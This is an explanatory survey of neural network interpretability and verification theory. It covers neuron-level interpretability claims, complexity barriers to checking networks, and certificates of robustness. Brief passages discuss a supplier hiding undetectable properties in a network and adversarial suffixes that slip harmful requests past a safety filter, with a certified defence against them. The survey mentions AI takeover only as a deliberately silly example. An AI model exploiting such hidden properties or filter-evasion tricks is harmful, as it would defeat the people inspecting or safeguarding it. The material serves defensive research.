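There is a mathematical reason to try neurons as the units of analysis. We can usually rotate the coordinates of the lists of numbers that a transformer passes between its layers, and adjust the weights to compensate, without changing any output, so no single number in a list has special status. In a hidden layer of neurons, however, the activation function acts on each number separately, so most rotations would change the result.

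Researchers had moved away from studying individual neurons because many seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to unrelated things. The usual example was a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, had helped find the original examples. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

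It is easy to find a similarity between two things after the fact, so the pool table is better evidence than the cat and the car. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi quotes a similar example from Cammarata about a neuron in a leading language model. The neuron was active mostly on "pr", but also on apparently random characters in web addresses and on some Bengali. Decoding the addresses revealed words containing "pr".

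Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends what it detects step by step during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no neuron in the original network's last layer was easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were in the improved network. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition predicts that unrelated concepts would share a neuron.

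His main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model. Neurons in such models can take positive or negative values, and he counts the two sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers depend on how weak an activation must be for the audit to ignore it, and on what counts as one job.

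That dependence makes the improvement over earlier work hard to measure. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi points out that this figure is not directly comparable with the new 90%. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7% figure. The sampling error is about plus or minus four percentage points, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as "one main meaning". Nanda thinks the essay defines it too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

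Others objected to the conclusions people drew. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far.

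### Testing the neurons

The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, with Cammarata as a co-author. It covers a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the results are not a direct test of the 90% figure. The researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations at every step, which raised the loss by 2.9%. By the rough conversion used for sparse autoencoders, this is like losing about a third of the model's weights. The damage is much less than Bushnaq's estimate, but the test is also easier because the remaining activations are the model's own.

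They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and gave it to another model, which acted as a judge. The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because even the description "Colorado" would separate most passages about Colorado from random text. A harder test was to switch the neuron off and simulate its strong activations, token by token, from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could repair at best. The judge also used the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because the judge had to go beyond the examples on which the descriptions were based.

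Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. They also find that descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's range, which account for most of the neuron's effect.

Independent results support this conclusion. Nine months before the essay, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons provide as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks like a mixture of unrelated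 concepts if judged by its inputs, but it adds the same thing to the output in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of these represented something related to the fact.

Even if every neuron had a single clear meaning, the rest of the model would still have superposition. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons all add their results to lists of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 of the neurons' arrows can be perpendicular to one another, so the others must interfere, as the five features did in the pentagon. Cammarata's evidence is mainly against the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron. It is less informative about how later layers separate the contributions of hundreds of thousands of neurons.

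Nanda also worries that descriptions of single neurons may be incomplete. He suggests that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a representation of socks. The example is deliberately silly, but GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and describing neurons one at a time doesn't rule out that a particular pair plays an important role.

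### Two regularities with formulas

Theorists have also found regularities in activations and weights that they can describe without interpreting any feature. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and Donoho described the best known in 2020 and called it neural collapse. They kept training image classifiers that already classified every training image correctly. In the last hidden layer, the activations for all images of one class shrank towards a single point. The points for the different classes ended up equally far from their common centre and at equal angles around it, and the output weights lined up with them.

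If K classes are represented by arrows of length 1, and the angle between every pair has the same cosine c, then the squared length of the arrows' sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K − 1). Neural collapse reaches this limit, so the classes are as far apart as they can be. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96°.

Theorists have proved that, with suitable penalties on large values, this arrangement minimises the loss if the last layer's activations can vary freely. That assumption removes the images from the problem, so the proof applies equally to true and random labels and therefore can't explain why a network generalises. It also reveals little about how a network classifies images, because the pneumonia network could collapse its scans to two points whether it sorted them by lungs or by hospital. The arrangement is also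 hard to apply to language models, because equal angles between 50,000 possible tokens would need at least 49,999 dimensions.

A more informative formula describes the weights in every layer. For each example, a gradient g lists how much a small change in each of a layer's inputs would change the network's output. Multiplying each entry of g by every entry gives a square table, ggᵀ, and averaging these tables over the training data gives the average gradient outer product. In 2024, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Belkin and two colleagues proposed that training makes WᵀW, a table calculated from the layer's weights, proportional to this average or to a power of it. Under this proposal, a layer learns to give most weight to the inputs that most affect the output. They found close agreement in several kinds of network and built a learning method that reweights its inputs by the same formula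 and learns features without backpropagation.

We can derive the formula for a linear network with one hidden layer and output AWx. The gradient with respect to x is the same for every example, and the average product is WᵀAᵀAW. Gradient flow keeps AᵀA − WWᵀ constant, by the same symmetry that fixed a² − b² in the two-weight network. If the starting weights are close to zero, this difference stays close to zero, so we can replace AᵀA with WWᵀ. The average product is then (WᵀW)², and its square root is WᵀW. The argument fails if the starting weights are large. In lazy training, for instance, W stays close to its random starting value whatever the gradients are.

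For nonlinear networks, Radhakrishnan and colleagues offered the formula as an observation rather than a theorem. In 2025, Enric Boix-Adserà, Belkin and others proved an exact relative of it for networks trained with weight decay. Training stops when the gradient of the loss with respect to W cancels the pull of weight decay, λW. Multiplying both by Wᵀ gives

WᵀW = −(1/λ) × average of qhᵀ

where h is the layer's input for an example and q is the gradient of the loss with respect to h. This formula matched trained weights better than the original and explains why the original works in most settings. It describes finished training, so it doesn't show how the network got there. Both formulas find the inputs that a layer depends on, but not what it computes from them.

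### Shapes and symmetries

Topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, places some limits on what a layer can do. Suppose the points of one class form a disc in a plane and those of the other form a ring around it, so no straight line separates them. A layer that only stretches and bends the plane can't pull the disc out of the ring, because that would require tearing. A third neuron can solve the problem by lifting the disc out of the plane, and ReLU neurons can also fold the plane or collapse parts of it.

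In 2020, Gregory Naitzat, Andrey Zhitnikov and Lek-Heng Lim counted the pieces and holes in such data after each layer of well-trained networks. They used the algebra of boundaries, the Alignment Forum post's example of useful abstraction. The counts fell from layer to layer, and faster with ReLUs than with smooth activation functions. The counts describe how classification simplifies the data, but two networks can simplify it equally while relying on different features.

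Shape matters more directly for features that are not single directions. In 2024, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart, so a model can compute the day two days after Saturday by rotating 103°. The circle occupies two dimensions, and neither has a meaning without the other. The simplest form of the linear hypothesis, with one direction for each concept, does not account for such features.

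The circle also reflects a symmetry, since moving every day forward by one doesn't change how days add up. Giovanni Marchetti and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under certain conditions, if a finite group of symmetries leaves a network's output unchanged, the network's weights must form waves suited to that group. The theory predicts the form of a feature before anyone examines the network, which is rare. But it requires an exact symmetry, and most of what a chatbot learns about ordinary subjects such as balloons has none.

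### Do different networks learn the same features?

If networks trained separately ended up with the same features, researchers could study one model and apply much of what they learned to the next. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, arguing that networks are converging on a shared model of reality, even when some train on pictures and others on text. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model represented the same items as most alike. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

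The choice of measure affected the conclusion. Centred kernel alignment, a popular measure, compares all the similarities between examples at once, and it rises with the width of the networks even when they have nothing in common. For two sets of independent random activations with d numbers for each of n examples, its value is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 examples, it is 0.09 for a width of 100 and 0.8 for a width of 4,000. Someone comparing increasingly large models could mistake this rise for evidence that their representations are converging.

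In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by shuffling the examples and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed about which examples are nearest neighbours, but not about the distances between them. So a picture model and a text model may both place a cat near a dog and far from a lorry, without agreeing on the overall arrangement of examples.

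Two networks can place the same inputs near each other and still calculate differently. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. All of the networks arranged the numbers in circles, but some added the angles, while others averaged the two points on the circle and computed the answer from that average. Changing the architecture and training settings could change which algorithm a network learned.

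## What no general theory can compute or prove

The networks that do modular addition were small enough for people to work out which algorithm each had learned. A general theory would be more useful if it came with a method for doing this on any network. Several theorems rule out such methods. Some show that no algorithm can find the answer, and others show that every algorithm would take too long. Results from cryptography also show that a network's maker can hide the answer.

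### Networks that exist but cannot be computed

In 2022, Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen showed that for some problems, good weights exist but no training method can find them. They studied problems like those in compressed sensing, where a signal has to be recovered from few measurements.

A small version of the problem shows the difficulty. A scanner measures y = a₁z₁ + a₂z₂, where a₁ and a₂ are known positive numbers, and we want the pair (z₁, z₂) that fits the measurement with the smallest total size |z₁| + |z₂|. The answer is (y/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, y/a₂) if a₂ is larger. In either case, a trivial network gives the perfect answer for every y by multiplying y by one fixed number and putting the result in the right place.

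Now suppose an algorithm has to construct that network. It can read any finite number of digits of a₁ and a₂. If both numbers are 1.000… as far as it has read, a₂ could still be slightly larger or smaller than a₁. For y = 1, the right answer is very close to (0, 1) if a₂ is larger and (1, 0) if it is smaller. These points are 1.41 apart, so any output is wrong by at least about 0.7 in at least one case. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because the chances of being right in the two cases add up to at most 1.

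The full theorem says that for any whole numbers K ≥ 3 and L ≥ 1, there are classes of problems, well behaved by standard measures, for which accurate and stable networks exist but the following all hold:

- No algorithm, even a randomised one, can compute a network correct to K digits with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm can compute one correct to K − 1 digits, but any such algorithm needs an unlimited amount of training data.
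- Some algorithm can compute one correct to K − 2 digits from at most L training examples.

With K = 6, for example, four digits may be easy, five very expensive and six impossible.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm never receives exact real numbers. Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok examined that assumption in two papers. They first proved that no digital computer can solve every problem of a similar kind to any accuracy we ask for. They then showed that an idealised machine that stores real numbers exactly could solve such problems, though nobody has built one. In the tiny example, the machine would compare a₁ with a₂.

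An engineer could fairly reply that exact ties are rare. If a₁ and a₂ are random decimals between 0 and 1, their first digits differ nine times out of ten. Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions under which an algorithm can compute stable networks in which each further digit of accuracy requires roughly the same number of extra layers. The impossibility theorem doesn't show how often practical problems come close to a tie, so it is a reason to check such conditions for a particular scanner, but not to distrust all scanners.

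### Why checking a network is hard

That barrier doesn't apply to a finished network, because in principle we could run it on every input. But for a scan with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey, the number of possible inputs has over 2.4 million digits, so running them all would take too long.

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with an efficient algorithm. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that NP is the class in which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check efficiently. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means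 looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Such problems are NP-complete, which means that an efficient algorithm for one would give an efficient algorithm for everything in NP. Most experts believe that no such algorithm exists, and therefore that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved this as of December 2026.

In 2017, Guy Katz and four colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given list of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. For example, the conditions might be that every pixel is within 1% of its value in a certain scan and that the network scores "healthy" above "pneumonia". If no input satisfies both, the network is guaranteed not to score "healthy" above "pneumonia" for any scan within that range. A single input that satisfies both disproves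 the guarantee.

The obvious method, testing every on-off pattern of the neurons, is slow. Each ReLU neuron is either on (its total is positive) or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network is a linear formula, and a computer can test the conditions quickly. But 100 neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years.

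That only shows that one method is slow. To show that every method is slow on some networks, unless P = NP, Katz and colleagues turned a known NP-complete problem into a network. In 3-SAT, we have a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and want to know whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. A simplified version of their construction goes as follows:

1. Give the network one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, and use 1 − x for "not".
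2. For a clause with entries a, b and c, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 1 if any entry is 1, and never more than 1.
3. For each variable, compute ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x). This is 1 if x is exactly 0 or 1, and less in between.
4. Add everything up.

A network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons can encode a 3-SAT formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses, so that its output can reach 250 only if the formula can be satisfied. An efficient way to decide whether a network's output always stays below some number would therefore also solve 3-SAT efficiently.

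### How close trained networks come to the worst case

Networks trained for practical tasks may be easier to check than those built to encode 3-SAT puzzles, because the number of patterns can be much smaller than the maximum. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer switches on or off along a straight line, so 100 neurons divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions, each with one pattern. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that deep networks also have far fewer patterns than their depth would allow, both before and during training. Their estimate still grows roughly as the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, so it remains very large for images, which have many inputs.

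People do solve large instances of NP-complete problems. Eurasia Review describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003, and fourteen months later other researchers proved that no shorter one existed, after the equivalent of 85 years of work on a single processor. Katz and colleagues' program proved properties of networks with 300 neurons, too many to test every pattern.

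Training is the best example of a problem where a hardness theorem had little effect in practice. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in the late 1980s that training even a three-neuron network is NP-complete. Gradient descent nevertheless fits networks with over a million weights, even to random labels. One reason is that engineers can enlarge a network until it becomes easy to train. An inspector checking somebody else's network can't enlarge it. Partial success is also less useful to an inspector. A low training loss is useful however it was reached, but a search that finds no counterexample doesn't show that none exists.

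### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers who reverse-engineer networks face a similar search. Pythia-1B's 144 parts can be combined in about 2 × 10⁴³ ways. Ji and colleagues didn't have to try every combination to find the parts that handle brackets, but finding the smallest set of parts that does a job is a different problem.

In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how hard it is to find a small part of a plain feed-forward network that produces the same output as the whole. For a single input, deciding whether such a part exists within a given size limit is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The problem is probably harder still if the part must match the network on all inputs, because even checking a candidate then means considering every input. Several kinds of approximate answer are also hard to compute.

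Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by looking for a circuit with at least one neuron it can't do without, even if it may also contain hundreds it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this weaker problem is easy. Suppose a full network of 1,000 neurons gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. We list the neurons in any order and look for a point where removing the first i keeps the output right but removing one more spoils it. Halving the range each time finds such a point in about ten tests, and the circuit left after removing the first i can't do without the next neuron on the list. This result could identify a neuron worth studying, but it would be a poor basis for claiming to have found *the* mechanism, especially since different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.

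### What attribution scores leave out

A common shortcut is to skip the circuit and score each input by how much it contributed to the output. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved a limit on such scores that does not depend on computing time. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the network's output and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image. Second, if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both.

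One input is enough to show the problem. Let the baseline be 0, and compare these two models at x = 1:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both f and g equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so their only input must get a score of 1 in each case. But raising x to 1.01 raises f to 1.01 and lowers g to 0.98. A doctor who saw only the score could not tell whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the predicted risk.

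The theorem extends this to many inputs. It assumes that the family of models is rich enough to contain such alternatives, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under this assumption, no rule that uses only the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing on questions about how the output responds to changes near a given input.

This is again a worst case, and a trained network might behave more like f than like g. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks and found that the two popular methods often did little better than guessing. They recommend deciding exactly what we want to know and then running the model on inputs altered to answer that question. In the example, one extra run gives the answer.

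### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P ≠ NP, hard problems might still be solvable much faster than by trying every possibility. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps is not efficient in the formal sense, but for n = 100 it takes about a thousand steps, while trying all 2^n possibilities takes about 10³⁰. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption that rules this out for 3-SAT. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) says roughly that no algorithm can keep a fixed advantage over trying every possibility as the allowed clause length grows.

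On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved ETH. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm covers clauses of any fixed length, and its running time is dominated by

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. ETH is then false, and so is SETH, because SETH implies ETH.

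The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. Cook's *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026) mentions an algorithm from 1985 that takes about 1.62ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.69n). If the constant hidden by the O in OpenAI's formula is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the new algorithm takes about 2^(0.97n) steps for a million variables, and doesn't overtake the old one until there are around 10²⁶ variables. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers use.

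The disproof of ETH is probably correct. OpenAI published a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, though for a slightly weaker bound. A Lean proof can differ from the paper it is meant to support. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Hansen found such a mismatch in OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result. For ETH, however, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler versions of the argument. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which they describe as elementary and self-contained. Fortnow had not verified the original proof himself but considered it safe to assume that ETH was false. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review.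 Eurasia Review cautions that taking part in the review does not mean certifying the result.

Many published results assume ETH. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. For neural networks, the damage is limited:

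| Result | What it assumes | After the disproof |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient method can check every ReLU network | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| No efficient method can always find the smallest circuit for one input | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| Checking a network with n neurons and d inputs region by region, in roughly nᵈ steps, is close to the best possible | ETH | Loses its support |
| Computing attention accurately can take time nearly proportional to the square of the text's length | SETH | Loses its support |
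| Some good networks cannot be computed, and attribution scores can be uninformative | No assumption of this kind | Unaffected |

Vincent Froese and colleagues proved the result about regions in 2025, and Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved the one about attention in 2023. Both results could still be true because, as Fortnow stresses, the failure of ETH and SETH does not make their consequences false. For instance, Alman and Song's result could rest instead on the separate conjecture that finding two perpendicular vectors in a large collection takes nearly quadratic time.

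The new algorithm is also unlikely to help check a network. Fortnow explains that it offers nothing new for problems such as finding the shortest round trip, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a network would probably have the same drawback, since every number in the calculation takes many bits. If a network of 100 neurons became a formula with a million variables, the algorithm would need about 2^970,000 steps on the assumptions above, while testing the network directly would involve 2^100 patterns.

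### What a network's maker can hide

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can have properties that no efficient inspection will reveal, even to someone who can read every weight.

Those assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP, because a code is useless if only rare messages are hard to break. The disproof of ETH does not seem to undermine them. Impagliazzo told AFP that the result does not threaten computer security, though follow-up work might make stronger encryption necessary (carried in French by Boursorama, *L'hypothèse de leur vie renversée par une IA ?*).

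The usual reply is that ordinary training isn't designed to hide anything. Fairly simple tests revealed, for example, that the pneumonia network was using the hospital to make its predictions. But one successful discovery tells us little about how often a property escapes notice. The reply also depends on who made the network. A hospital that trains its own can reasonably hope to be far from the worst case, but not if it buys one from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the supplier could choose the worst case on purpose.

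## What can be proved about one particular network

A hospital that doesn't trust its supplier can still establish some facts about the network it has bought. How much it can establish depends on what it is willing to assume and how much computing power it can use.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is the method that assumes least. It replaces a single answer with a list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

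Suppose the hospital wants the right diagnosis to be on the list 90% of the time. It runs the network on 999 scans that have known diagnoses and weren't used in training. Each scan's score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis. The hospital takes the 900th smallest score, say 0.7. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.7, which means a probability of at least 30%. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 95%, the list contains only pneumonia. If it gives "pneumonia" 60% and "healthy" 40%, the list contains both.

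The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new scan and the 999 others are exchangeable, every ordering of the 1,000 is equally likely. The score of the new patient's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, provided there are no ties. It is no larger than the 900th smallest of the others exactly when its rank is 900 or lower, which has probability 900/1,000. With n calibration examples and an error allowance of α, the rank to use is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

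This argument holds for any network, even one that gives random answers, though the lists would then be too long to be useful. It therefore doesn't explain how the network reaches a diagnosis.

Conformal prediction supplies only part of the statistical confidence that Bartlett asked for in Thomas's interviews, because the 90% is an average over patients. If one scan in ten shows pneumonia, the lists could be right for 95% of healthy patients and only 45% of those with pneumonia. Calibrating separately for each diagnosis fixes this problem but requires enough examples of each.

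The guarantee also fails when the data shift. Lists calibrated on scans from the pneumonia network's two training sources would have had no guarantee in Indiana, because scans from there are not exchangeable with the others. The hospital could recalibrate on Indiana scans, but it would first have to collect several hundred with reliable diagnoses.

### Certificates for small changes

A certificate is a proof that a given network satisfies a stated property. Most certificates are about robustness, meaning that no small change to a particular input will change the network's answer. Checking this exactly is NP-complete, so most practical tools calculate bounds instead. A bound can prove that a network is robust, but the network may still be robust when the bound fails to prove it.

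Bound propagation starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every neuron, layer by layer. We can try it on the earlier network for "one or the other but not both", which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At the input (1, 0) its output is 1. Suppose each input can change by up to 0.1, and we want to prove that the output stays above 0.5. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first neuron does too, and the second lies between 0 and 0.2. These ranges guarantee that the output is at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is too low to prove that it stays above 0.5.

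The property is still true, but the bound is too low to prove it because it combines the smallest value of one neuron with the largest value of the other, and these occur at different inputs. Better methods track how each neuron depends on the inputs. If s is the sum of the inputs, the second neuron is never more than ½(s − 0.8) in this range. The output is then at least s − (s − 0.8) = 0.8, which proves the property. When these bounds are still too loose, a program can check the cases "neuron on" and "neuron off" separately, but each split can double the work.

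Randomised smoothing can handle much larger networks because it uses only their outputs. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. We add random noise with standard deviation σ to every input number, run the network on many noisy copies, and take the most common answer. If this answer has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no change to the input shorter than

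σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16.

The worst possible network shows why. The noisy inputs that get the winning answer form a region with probability p. Of all such regions, the one that loses probability fastest as the centre of the noise moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original input. Moving the centre a distance r towards that boundary leaves a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which falls to one half only when the centre reaches the boundary.

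In practice we have to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all agreed, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

Such a radius is small for a scan with a million pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It covers turning one pixel from black to white or changing every pixel by 0.1%, both of which are changes of length 1. Changing every pixel by 1% has length 10, far outside the radius. The certificate also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so the hospital would have to use the vote in place of the original network.

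### The largest certified networks

By 2025, researchers had certified modest properties of some large networks. The benchmarks for the field's annual verification competition include VGG-16, an image network with 138 million weights. Tools have answered some of the questions about it, which involve changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to a 552-million-weight denoising network combined with a 305-million-weight classifier. They certified the correct label for 71% of ImageNet test images against changes of length up to 0.5.

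Certifying a network against changes to every pixel is difficult even for small photographs. Also in 2022, Bohang Zhang and colleagues designed a network to be easy to certify and tested it on CIFAR-10, allowing every input number to change by about 3%. They certified the correct answer for about 40% of the test images, and the network classified only about 55% correctly when the images were unchanged.

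Some certificates for language models cover a safety filter. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues studied attacks that add meaningless text to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. Their method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20, and runs the filter on every version. If the attacker added at most 20 tokens, one of these versions is the original request, so a filter that flags the original will also catch the altered one. With Llama 2 as the filter, the method was guaranteed to detect 92% of the harmful requests in their test, and it let 94% of the harmless ones through. Nobody seems to have certified a claim as broad as "this chatbot never gives dangerous advice".

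The certificates for Carlini's and Kumar's systems use only the networks' outputs, so certification has scaled best where it doesn't require understanding the network.

### Proofs from a mechanism

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no feed-forward layers, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest usually gets most of the attention.

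They then used different amounts of this knowledge to prove lower limits on accuracy. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| What the proof uses | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every possible input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The model's division into separate paths | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| The mechanism in more detail | About 2 million | 70.2% |
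| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | About 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof with 34 million operations relies on the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. So if the model is right on inputs made up of just the largest number, the last number and one other, it is also right on inputs that mix several such cases. The shorter proofs don't check even these simpler inputs one by one. They assume that whatever they leave out does as much harm as possible.

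The models' real accuracy was the same throughout, so the lower guarantees result from what the shorter proofs leave out. Some of these proofs replace the table of attention scores with its single strongest pattern. They gave better guarantees for models where that pattern was more dominant, though even the clearest trend accounted for only 41% of the variation.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes using compact proofs to grade explanations, since accurate explanations give tighter bounds and simple ones give shorter proofs. This could help when several explanations seem to fit one network. In 2024, Wilson Wu and three colleagues tried the approach on networks that had learned to combine reorderings of five objects. Other researchers had already explained these networks in different ways, but their explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Wu's group found a new explanation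 that led to proofs three times faster than checking every input, and these proofs guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks.

Small errors are the main obstacle to doing this for larger models. Suppose 10,000 leftover errors of 0.01 each add up in one neuron. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 1, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it rules out that they all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues met this problem even with one layer. When they simplified three tables of weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why such errors cancel. They also acknowledge that their proofs gave them no fundamentally new insights into the models.

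### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies AI safety, wants to reason about networks without requiring proof. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. A heuristic argument would give an estimate of about 1 for the total error in the last example. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong in light of new information.

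ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the more concrete goal the group adopted in 2025. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run random inputs through it, and ARC wants to do better by reasoning from the weights.

A single neuron's average output can be calculated from its weights if the distribution of its inputs is known. Suppose the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the two inputs are independent and follow standard bell curves. The weighted sum of the inputs then also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, so the average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically still be off by about 0.006.

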